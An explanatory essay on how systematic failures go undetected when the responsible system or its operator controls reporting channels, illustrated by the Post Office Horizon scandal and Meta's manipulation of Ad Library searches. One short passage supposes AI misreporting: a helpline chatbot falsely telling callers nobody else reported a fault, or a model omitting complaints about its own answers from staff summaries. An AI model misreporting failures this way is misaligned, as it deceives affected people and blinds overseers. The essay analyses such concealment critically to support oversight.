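# Detecting an AI System's Systematic Failures When It Controls the Reporting Channels

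## How people discover that a failure is shared

A systematic failure harms many people through one common cause, but each of them sees only their own case. For example, a scoring model might wrongly refuse loans to people from certain postcodes. The people affected rarely have access to the system's code or logs, so they usually learn that others have the same problem by comparing experiences. They do this through reporting channels, which are any routes that carry word of a harm to other affected people, the public or an overseer. Examples include feeds, search engines, forums, helplines and complaint forms.

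Software now runs many of the channels that carry people's reports of failures. It orders feeds, answers helplines and sorts complaints. Sometimes the system at fault, or its operator (the company or body that runs it), also runs the channel through which people would complain about it. That system or operator then has channel control, the power to decide which reports the channel records, shows, ranks, answers or removes. Many people may each notice a failure without anyone outside the operator learning that the cases are related. This matters for every later safeguard. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a review of how people supervise automated systems, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight.

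### Why one case proves little

A bank may refuse a borrower because of a poor credit record, a mistyped income figure, or a scoring model that treats the borrower's group unfairly. The refusal letter looks the same in each case. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that one bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, but a build-up of similar reports may. Unrelated accidents seldom resemble each other closely, so each matching report makes a common cause more likely.

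Some harms are visible only when cases are compared. If a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another that is equally creditworthy, nobody can detect the disparity from a single refusal. For this reason, Dai and colleagues argue for aggregated individual reporting, which collects reports from people affected by one system and analyses them together to find patterns. Some versions rerun a statistical test as each report arrives.

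Comparison can also give people the words for what happened to them. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl use the case of Carmita Wood, who could neither interpret nor describe what she had gone through when no term for it existed. Wood came to understand it after speaking to Lin Farley of Cornell University, who had been discussing unwanted sexual advances with students in a seminar. The term "sexual harassment" came out of those discussions. The process depended on a forum where people could compare their experiences.

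Personalised services make it harder for people to discover that a failure is shared. Readers of a printed newspaper all see the same advertisements and know that others see them too, while each reader of the online edition sees a personalised selection. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues call this loss of shared context "epistemic fragmentation" in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. It reduces complaints because the most vulnerable people have historically relied on others to complain about advertising for them. For example, a financial adviser might recognise a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might notice that an advertisement exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies. With targeting, the adviser or teacher may never see the advertisement. Harms of omission are even harder to report, because a person who is never shown advertisements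 for well-paid jobs doesn't know what they have missed.

### The stages between a harm and the record

Even after somebody notices a harm, much still has to happen before it appears in an incident database, which records harms and near harms involving AI systems. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path as a funnel with six filters. The right-hand column below follows a hypothetical borrower whom a faulty model has refused.

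| Stage | What has to happen | How the borrower's case can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone is able to notice it | The refusal looks like any other refusal |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system | The borrower blames an old unpaid bill and does not know that software made the decision |
| Recording | Someone creates a record, and the record survives | The borrower complains by telephone and the agent logs nothing |
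| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The complaint stays in the lender's files |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper runs the story in a language that no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | The article describes a general pattern, and the editors want a discrete event |

Mengesha and colleagues name six biases along this path: visibility, detection, disclosure incentives, media salience, geography and language, and victim voice. They do not tie each bias to one stage, and several act at more than one. Language, for instance, affects both whether a journalist hears of a case and whether the article reaches a database. Visibility and detection matter most at the start, where people may never recognize a slow or diffuse harm as an event. Disclosure incentives matter most where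 a company holds the only record, while media salience and victim voice help determine which cases a reporter takes up. The losses multiply, so if each of the six biases removed half of the remaining harms, about 16 in 1,000 would reach the database.

The failures that get recorded are not a random sample. A US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral has a high chance of being included, and a case of algorithmic bias that goes through the courts has a moderate one. Mengesha and colleagues give the lowest chance to a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No claimant has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Many systematic failures are similarly diffuse, undramatic and hard to attribute.

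In a favourable case from April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think that the timeline of X (formerly Twitter) roughly aggregated these reports, because likes and reposts showed that many people had met the same behaviour and objected to it. The fault also made for funny or alarming posts. At around the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises that appeared to be linked to long use of ChatGPT, but these led to no comparably decisive public step. Dai and colleagues speculate that Reddit's format, which favours individual stories, may have been part of the reason, but concede that this second problem was probably too complex for a rollback to fix.

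### Three forms of channel control

In these examples, reports went missing without anyone suppressing them. An AI system's control of the reporting channels causes further losses, which can happen in different ways.

The operator may decide what the channel shows. Managers can have posts removed, tell helpline staff to treat every call as an isolated problem, pay a claimant who then keeps silent, or choose not to count failures. Manheim and Homewood note that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look for them aggressively, and think this kind of after-the-fact oversight provides a strong argument against allowing undisclosed accidents. People decide whether to hide failures and whether to look for them, though hiding them is morally and often legally different from not looking.

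An automated channel may instead lose reports as a side effect of its objective, without any employee intending it. A recommender system (software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed) that maximises clicks will rank a dull complaint about a loan refusal below almost everything else. A spam filter may delete fifty near-identical complaints because near-identical posts are typical of spam, even though the similarity would have revealed the common cause. Automated systems can also produce data that appears to confirm their mistakes. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, where software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, the officers record more crimes there, and the feedback masks the original error.

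Finally, the model may misreport failures. A helpline chatbot might tell a caller that nobody else has described the fault when dozens have, or a model that summarises complaints for staff might leave out those about its own answers. The chatbot's false statement could be a fabrication, or it may have no access to other callers' records, or its training may have favoured reassuring replies. Showing that a model deliberately concealed a failure would require further evidence.

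Operators' decisions to suppress complaints are far better documented than the loss of complaints through filtering or ranking, or misreporting by models. Organisations keep emails and minutes, former employees can describe what happened, and courts can compel disclosure. To show that a ranking objective buried a set of complaints, an investigator needs logs that usually only the operator has, and much of what is known about models misreporting comes from experiments rather than real-world harm. The affected person cannot tell these causes apart, because in each case the complaint gets no response. The remedy does depend on the cause, since a penalty for concealment will not repair a spam filter. The causes can also overlap. An operator who learns that its filter deletes complaints and leaves it unchanged has decided to let the deletions continue.

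### How much hiding it takes

A small calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a fault harms 1,000 people and that 5% of them post about it, which makes 50 posts. One observer, perhaps a journalist, sees a tenth of those posts, or 5 on average, and begins to suspect a pattern after seeing three. If each post reaches the observer independently of the others, the number seen follows, very nearly, a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events. Where λ is the average number seen, the chance of seeing at least three is

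P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2).

The subtracted term is the chance of seeing fewer than three posts. With λ = 5, the observer notices the pattern about 88% of the time. If the channel hides half the posts, λ falls to 2.5 and the chance of noticing falls to 46%. If it hides nine tenths, λ falls to 0.5 and the chance is about 1%. A tenfold drop in visible posts therefore makes discovery about sixty times less likely, because the observer needs to see at least three.

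The 5% is an assumption that is about right for official complaints about fraud but too low for complaints of every kind. Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, one of the private organisations that take consumer complaints in North America. The estimate is based on surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Using the same surveys, Anderson (2021) reports in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* that victims complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of instances. People who do not know that software has harmed them presumably complain less often than people who know they have lost money.

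Real channels break the other assumptions, and not always in the same direction:

- Groups report at different rates. If only 1% of those harmed post, λ is 1 and the observer has an 8% chance of noticing, with nothing hidden at all.
- Reports influence each other. One popular post prompts others, and organised campaigns such as review bombing (a flood of hostile reviews, often from people with no experience of the product) can produce three matching reports, or three thousand, without a fault behind them.
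- Channels rarely hide posts one at a time and at random. A filter tends to treat similar posts alike. If it hid all of them nine times in ten and none of them the tenth time, the chance of discovery would be about 9% instead of 1%, and everything would hang on one ranking decision.
- There is usually more than one observer. With nine tenths of the posts hidden, ten observers who each see a different tenth of the feed have about a 13% chance that at least one of them finds three posts.

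The last figure changes a lot if the ten observers talk to each other. Five posts remain on average, and someone who could see all of them would again have an 88% chance of finding at least three. In this example, pooling the remaining reports fully offsets the hiding, which is the main practical argument for collecting reports in one place.

### Reading a count of reports

Three matching posts are stronger evidence of a shared failure in a service with 1,000 users than in one with 100 million, where a few people will always have similar bad luck. Turning a count into a rate requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of people or uses that could have led to a harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three quantities: how readily people observe and report harms, how widely people use the system, and how often each use does harm.

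In their example of driverless cars, the number of reported crashes rose while the rate per mile fell. The crash reports that manufacturers and operators must file with the US road safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

The mileage is much less certain than the crash counts. In a draft dated April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues put it at 78 million and 156 million miles, apparently because they read an industry association's figures as yearly distances. The later version treats them as running totals. With the draft's own crash counts of 526 and 975, the rate would have fallen only from about 6.7 to 6.3 crashes per million miles. The rate falls in both versions, but the size of the improvement depends almost wholly on the mileage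 estimate, even in a field where crash reports are compulsory and mileage is published. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how many people used them or how many decisions they made.

When the operator controls the reporting channel, exposure data alone is not enough to interpret a trend in reports. A steady reporting bias barely distorts the trend because it affects both years alike, but a change in the bias does distort it. If the operator alters its ranking or moves its complaint form to a less visible page, reports will fall as they would if the system had become safer.

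### Out-of-band reporting

The obvious response is to report out-of-band, meaning by a route that neither the monitored system nor its operator runs. A complaint about a chatbot is out-of-band if it goes to a regulator, but not if it is typed into the chatbot or a form on the company's website. Wei and Heim set out seven design dimensions for AI incident reporting, including who submits reports, who receives them and whether reporters stay anonymous, and the choice of recipient matters most here.

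Dai and colleagues sort reporting schemes by who administers them. A company that collects reports about its own product knows when it released each update, can gather more data quickly and can repair the fault. It can also ignore the findings or avoid disclosing them. The company cannot overrule an outside body, such as a charity or a public agency, in this way. An outside body can also bring press or legal pressure, but it knows almost nothing beyond what the reports contain. Organisations that use another company's product fall in between. A hospital that gathers its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool gives them a route outside the vendor's control, but a patient with a grievance against the hospital would need a route outside the hospital's control too.

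Reporting channels outside the operator's control can still partly depend on the operator. A victims' forum may belong entirely to its members but depend on the operator's search engine for new members to find it. A regulator may receive complaints directly but rely on the company to say how many customers were at risk. The regulator's dependence is hard to avoid because outside channels can count harms, but the operator usually holds the data on how many people were exposed. Outside channels also need funding. Foundations fund many outside audits, and Dai and colleagues observe that many of the groups behind such audits cease to exist.

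## The Post Office Horizon system: users told they were the only one

Horizon is the till and accounting software that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in September 1999. Fujitsu supplied and operated it. Horizon is conventional software, not AI, but the people it harmed faced the difficulty described above because they had to report a systematic failure to the organisations responsible for it. The system connected about 14,000 branches, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. Subpostmasters ran many of these branches under contract to the Post Office, often alongside their own shop.

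Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never happened, and the Post Office treated them as real. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people using Horizon evidence. At least 50 others were prosecuted but not convicted. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office itself prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Many more people lost money or their contracts without going to court. By mid-2025, the financial redress schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants.

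### How a software fault became a debt

A branch balanced its books at the end of each trading period, at first every week and later every four or five weeks. Horizon calculated how much cash should be in the till by adding receipts to the opening balance and subtracting payments. The subpostmaster then counted the cash. If the count was less than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

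A shortfall can come from a theft, a miscount or a wrong figure in the software. Suppose a branch opens with £5,000, takes in £2,000 and pays out £1,500, which leaves £5,500. If Horizon records a £300 deposit twice, it will expect £5,800, and the branch will seem to have lost £300 although no cash is missing. In the High Court's ruling on the software, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Mr Justice Fraser (2019) accepted the evidence of Mr Latif, a subpostmaster who had moved £2,000 between two terminals and seen it disappear from the system. The Post Office insisted that this could not have happened if Latif had followed the procedure, even though it had used him to train other subpostmasters.

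Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate. A branch could not start the next trading period until the subpostmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures. Subpostmasters had to make up shortfalls of less than £150 in cash. From 2005, they could "settle centrally" for larger shortfalls, which meant paying the Post Office over time.

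The contract did not make subpostmasters liable for every shortfall, but the Post Office told them that it did. According to the Court of Appeal in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the claimants in the civil litigation argued that they were liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants. The Post Office's letters demanded payment for any loss. Fraser found that these letters misstated the law and called them "oppressive behaviour". The Post Office also expected subpostmasters to prove that they were not responsible for a shortfall, even though most of the records that might have proved it belonged to the Post Office or Fujitsu.

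This arrangement also concealed evidence of the fault. When subpostmasters covered a shortfall from their savings, the cash in the till matched Horizon's figure. Some who could not pay falsified their accounts, which hid the discrepancy and gave the Post Office an offence to prosecute.

### The channels that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled

The Post Office told subpostmasters with accounting problems to ring its helpline. When they challenged a shortfall there, the Post Office still treated the sum as an undisputed debt. Many callers came away believing that nobody else had the problem. Martin Griffiths's branch in Ellesmere Port began to show repeated shortfalls in about 2009, and he sought help from the helpline for about four years. His family say he was made to feel he was the only person who could not balance his accounts, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry records that a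 large number of postmasters made the same complaint. Griffiths's sister told him about other people with unexplained shortfalls, but by then he was too depressed to respond, and he took his own life in 2013.

Jacqueline McDonald made 256 calls about transactions and balancing before the audit that led to her suspension, and says she received no meaningful help. Another witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that a discrepancy of perhaps £160 doubled within a week and then doubled again, and that weekly calls to the helpline achieved nothing. The Post Office did not challenge such testimony at the inquiry, and the first volume of the inquiry's report makes no findings on individual cases. Still, matching accounts from so many independent callers are good evidence that this response was common.

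Some calls went on to Fujitsu's support centre, which opened a record called a PEAK for each incident and entered known faults in a Known Error Log. Staff there could compare reports from different branches. A PEAK from April 2001 concerned "phantom sales" at several branches, and at one of them Royal Mail engineers had seen the false transactions appear. Fujitsu nevertheless blamed the operators, a conclusion Fraser called "simply and entirely unsupportable". In other PEAKs, staff ruled out user error and then closed the case with a misleading code. Fujitsu also kept no central count of the bugs that complaints had revealed. As far as the Court of Appeal could tell, the Post Office had not disclosed any PEAK or Known Error Log in the 42 prosecutions before it.

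Audits could not settle the question either, because comparing the cash in a branch with Horizon's figure could confirm a discrepancy but not show which number was wrong. Fujitsu held a complete record of each branch's keystrokes, but the Post Office did not consult it before deciding how to handle discrepancies, and Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance. In October 2012, the Post Office's ordinary management data attributed the reversal of a £76.09 bill payment to the subpostmaster at Lepton. He paid the sum but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. The keystroke record then showed that he had not made it.

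The Post Office prosecuted criminal cases itself and used statements about Horizon from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu employee. In several of these, dated between October 2012 and April 2013, Jenkins expressed full confidence that Horizon would record data accurately. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them. Clarke advised that this omission had put the Post Office in breach of its duty to disclose evidence to defendants. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the Post Office had used Jenkins as an independent expert, because the breach was the same either way.

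Subpostmasters also could not tell whether somebody else had changed their accounts. Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely, and an inserted transaction looked as if the subpostmaster had made it. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and might not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office, which had made misleading public statements as a result. The facts emerged through the evidence of Mr Roll, a former Fujitsu employee. Fujitsu had no logs of this privileged access from before 2009, and until July 2015 its logs recorded only when users logged on and off. The experts therefore could not say with confidence how often staff had altered branch data.

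### How the pattern emerged outside

A subpostmaster with unexplained losses first contacted the trade magazine Computer Weekly in 2002, according to its article *The British public are waking up to the scandal*. The magazine published nothing on the subject for seven years. The Global Investigative Journalism Network reports that a Computer Weekly journalist had put aside a letter from the subpostmaster Alan Bates because it was hard to build a story on one person's account. Then, in 2008, Lee Castleton contacted the magazine with a similar account. His branch in Bridlington had shown deficits over twelve weeks in 2004, and he went bankrupt after refusing to pay the £27,000 that the Post Office demanded. *Bankruptcy, prosecution and disrupted livelihoods* (Thomson, 2009) told the stories of seven subpostmasters, including Castleton.

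Other subpostmasters could recognise their own experience in the seven cases, although the cases could not show how often Horizon failed. Later in 2009, subpostmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Two members of parliament also passed on constituents' concerns to the responsible minister that year. After a regional BBC programme in February 2011, more subpostmasters emailed the presenter. Wallis (2011), a journalist working on the story, published some of these emails under changed names. The magazine, the Alliance and the BBC all gave subpostmasters an out-of-band way to report problems.

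In 2012 the Post Office appointed an outside firm, Second Sight, to review Horizon. The firm concluded that the system could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. The Post Office continued to defend Horizon. In August 2015 it told subpostmasters there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches featured in another BBC programme.

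By then the Alliance was preparing to sue. About 555 claimants eventually joined the group litigation, which the High Court authorised in March 2017. The case gave them access to Fujitsu's logs, but only with difficulty. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, a briefing found among the Post Office's documents, Fraser criticised the Post Office for first denying that the known error logs existed, then calling them irrelevant, and finally claiming they were outside its control. Fujitsu did not disclose some 5,000 more log entries until September 2019, after the trial had ended.

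The claimants' IT expert, Mr Coyne, worked with a team through about 7,500 of Fujitsu's records and based his analysis on individual incidents. Dr Worden, the Post Office's expert, started from the system's architecture and read far fewer records, but still accepted that there was strong evidence of about a dozen bugs causing lasting discrepancies. Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence and ruled on 16 December 2019 that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that there was a material risk that both that version and its successor had caused shortfalls. The ruling came about 19 years after subpostmasters first complained and ten years after Computer Weekly's article. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it.

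### Deliberate concealment and isolated cases

Fujitsu and the Post Office deliberately withheld some information about bugs from branches. In 2010 their staff considered a note about a bug that was affecting about 40 branches, and neither organisation had told those branches about it. The note's listed risks included a loss of confidence in Horizon, an effect on court cases, and giving branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". Fraser concluded that the two organisations kept the information to themselves so that the Post Office could keep asserting that Horizon's data was sound.

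In August of that year Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote a report that considered whether to commission an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt all its prosecutions. He also cited past prosecutions as evidence that subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. This was circular, because those prosecutions had relied on Horizon's figures. Guilty pleas were weak evidence too. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry considers it very likely that lawyers advised many defendants to admit false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant immediate imprisonment.

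Later decisions were similar. In August 2013 Clarke recorded being told that somebody had ordered that minutes of a weekly call about Horizon's defects be destroyed. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for an investigation of a blogger's claims about Horizon. A colleague began to arrange one but called it off the same day. The Post Office redacted the reasons from the emails.

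Subpostmasters would have struggled to see the pattern even without these decisions. As Fraser put it, each could have personal experience of only "one small element of the Horizon system". If a bug affected 40 of 14,000 branches at random, a subpostmaster who asked ten others would have had about a 3% chance of finding one with the same fault. The pattern was harder still to see because the Post Office issued more than 100,000 accounting corrections a year from 2006, for many different reasons. When a correction repaired the effects of a bug, the subpostmaster could see that the figure had changed but not that a bug had caused the error.

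Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to its bugs, but the false assurances came from people, because the system made no claims about its own reliability. It is less clear what those people knew. Helpline staff who saw only their own calls may have sincerely believed that a caller was the only one affected. Fujitsu's support staff had much less excuse, because some of their records linked a fault to several branches. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu to diagnose faults, and Fujitsu's staff sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office about them. But the Post Office had a contractual right to any information Fujitsu held about Horizon and could have asked for it.

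The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. It says the Post Office still maintained the "fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. The Post Office and Fujitsu now acknowledge that many of the shortfalls were illusory. In July 2025, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised and said that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters" and that many people had made harmful choices over two decades (Post Office, 2025).

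The inquiry left the detailed evidence about who knew what to later volumes. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that these volumes could not appear before September and would probably take longer. The police were waiting for them before recommending any charges.

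## Meta's control of the tools used to study its own harms

In the Horizon case, journalists and lawyers found the pattern by comparing individual accounts. Regulators and researchers who study a social media platform can sometimes find a pattern sooner by searching its content directly, but they usually depend on the operator for tools and data. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has offered outsiders several such tools but has altered, restricted or closed some of them.

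The best-documented example concerns scam advertisements. In late 2025 the Reuters journalists Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, policy and safety staff had written over four years. Their stories won a Pulitzer, and the Pulitzer Prizes website reproduces them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view of how the company handles fraud.

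### Scam advertisements and unanswered reports

In December 2024 Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. They put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. A broader estimate, which included illegal gambling and banned products, came to 10.1% of Meta's revenue for 2024, or about $16 billion. Stone called this figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that Meta had later settled on a lower one, which he declined to give.

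Many criminals committed the frauds, but Meta let them through under the same rules. It banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Below that threshold, it charged suspected fraudsters more to win auctions for advertising space, which Stone said made them less competitive. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from wrongful bans, but this one also meant that Meta kept selling space to advertisers it had rated as probable fraudsters.

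Personalisation had the side effect of hiding the scale of the problem from users, because people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them, while people who ignore them may see few. Meta's handling of complaints is harder to excuse. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The staff hoped to reduce this figure to 75%, so Meta could no longer attribute the failures to oversight.

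A hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. She reported the account several times and asked her friends to do the same, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. After about a month, a former colleague told her that he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues had also lost money by the time Meta took the account offline.

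### How Meta cleaned up the searches in Japan

In 2018 Meta introduced the Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms that anyone can search by keyword. It let regulators find scam ads that Meta's software would never have shown them. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements, some of them made with AI. Meta's staff noted that the regulators treated these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

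Meta feared that Japan would soon make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff believed that verification would reduce fraud. They also estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could lose Meta up to 4.8% of its revenue. The company responded with a general drive against scam ads in Japan, and with a narrower procedure aimed at the library:

1. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library.
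2. They ran the same searches themselves.
3. They deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.
4. They repeated the searches until few or no such ads came up.

Within a few months, the staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week and none on the last four days. They described this work as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and wrote that they wanted problem ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". The regulators were poorly placed to prevent this because they were testing Meta with its own search engine, and a search engine's operator can ordinarily see what people type into it.

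Fumiaki Kobayashi, a member of Japan's governing party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta's staff cited the interview as a success. Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared, though it may have had other reasons. The ministry responsible declined to comment to Reuters.

Meta then added the tactic to what its staff called a "general global playbook" and used it in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff compiled a long list of keywords meant to imitate searches regulators might make. The playbook also described how to delay new rules. A year before it expected a rule, Meta was to offer voluntary verification and ask for time for it to work. Six months later it would verify only "new and risky" advertisers, and if the government still insisted on verifying everyone, it would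 ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which left out fraudulent ads that Meta had already removed. Its systems began to recheck every ad that appeared in a new search, so only ads that someone had looked for got a second check. Managers considered removing keyword search but decided against it because they were wary of how regulators would react.

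### Why the searches improved more than the platform

Suppose that a country has 10,000 scam ads and that the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes 475 of those 500, the regulators see a fall of 95%. The total has dropped to 9,525, a fall of less than 5%. If *s* is the share of all scam ads that the searches can find and *d* is the proportion of those that Meta deletes, then

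measured fall = *d*, and actual fall = *s* × *d*.

The two are equal only if the searches can find every scam ad, or if Meta deletes the other ads at the same rate.

The size of the gap depends on *s*. If scammers in Japan relied heavily on a few celebrities' names, the searches might have found 60% of their ads, and deleting 95% of these would have cut the total by 57%. This would have been a substantial improvement, but the regulators would still have overestimated it. Only Meta had the data to calculate *s*. New ads also complicate the calculation, because a banned advertiser could open another account with little more than an email address, a name and a date of birth. If it then avoided the watched keywords, the total would rise again without the new ads appearing in the searches.

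In 2024, Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's entire profit there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry later said that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. The ministry had also introduced its own scanning software and a public reporting site that year. When Meta tested the effect of verification alone in the markets that required it, it found a fall of up to 29%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in the advertiser's other target countries. Staff wrote that the revenue had moved there and that the harm would follow. A Taiwanese regulator could therefore record a real fall at home without being able to see the increase elsewhere.

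### Testing Meta's reply

Stone said removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta removed them from its platforms at the same time. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform.

The first point is correct, and the deletions presumably spared some people from fraud. The second would hold if the searches were a fair sample, but they weren't, because Meta's staff had imitated them to choose which ads to delete. The staff's phrase "prevalence perception" suggests they understood that what regulators saw could differ from how common the ads were.

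Meta has also cited its removal of more than 134 million scam ads in roughly the first ten months of 2025, but removals can rise either because a company gets better at finding scam ads or because criminals place more of them. Stone's statement that user reports of scams fell by about half in a year is better evidence, because Meta did not select those reports by keyword. But the reports pass through Meta's own channel, and people whose reports go unanswered may stop sending them.

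Evidence from outside Meta suggests that the problem remained large. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* cites US Federal Trade Commission data in which reported losses from frauds that started on social media reached $2.1 billion for 2025, with the largest losses on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. At the British bank Lloyds, 68% of customers' fraud reports concern scams that began on Meta's platforms. These figures do not depend on the Ad Library. However, they include scams that reached people through private messages or free listings, and a single year's losses cannot show whether scam ads became more or less common.

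Meta had a more direct measure, the share of its revenue that came from prohibited ads. In late 2024 executives planned to reduce this share from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. The planned 28% reduction was far smaller than the one in the Japanese searches, where scam ads nearly disappeared, though the plan was worldwide and covered more than scams. Meta also tracked the share in individual markets. In the second half of 2024 a specialist team cut prohibited ads from 19% to 9% of advertising revenue from China. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Regulators would have learned much more from these figures than from keyword searches about whether scam ads were decreasing.

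### The lawsuits in 2026

In May 2026 the County of Santa Clara, California, sued Meta over scam ads. Its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* alleges that the search clean-up did not meaningfully change how common the ads were, because Meta did not take steps such as blocking the advertisers behind them. The county's lawyers drew on public documents and relied on Reuters's reporting for this claim, so the complaint does not independently confirm it.

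On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Attorney General's Office accuses the company of telling the public it had sophisticated defences while it failed to curb the ads. The state wants civil penalties, repayment to consumers and an order that Meta change its practices. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year.

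Private claimants have had mixed results. Their main obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230, because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the fraudulent ads. The investors who sued say they lost more than $300 million. The court dismissed their case in June anyway, on the ground that federal securities law overrode the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). In a related case, *Suddeth*, Section 230 barred the claims, which focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified the ads. In September Meta asked a federal appeals court to end another case, arguing that its terms of service never promised to protect users from all misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes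 Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

None of these rulings concerned the Ad Library. The surviving suits may still produce evidence about it, because each side must hand over relevant documents before a trial. Meta's own counts of scam ads before and after the clean-up would largely settle how much of the improvement was real.

### Researchers' tools and data

Researchers can avoid the weakness of keyword searches by collecting ads from the screens of people who see them. In September 2020, the Ad Observatory team at New York University released a browser extension that did this. Volunteers who installed it sent the team the political ads that Facebook showed them, along with information about why Facebook had targeted them. More than 6,500 people had joined by October, when Facebook told the team to stop.

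On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, and cut off their access to the Ad Library's data feed and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Facebook said that the extension gathered data by unauthorised means, including data about people who had not agreed to take part, and that the company had acted in line with a privacy programme required by the Federal Trade Commission. The concern had a precedent in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began with an academic's app that harvested the data of users' friends. The researchers replied that their extension collected no private information about friends and that the people who had not agreed to take part were advertisers. On 5 August an official at the Commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that its order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public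 interest. Facebook then accepted that the order had not compelled it to act.

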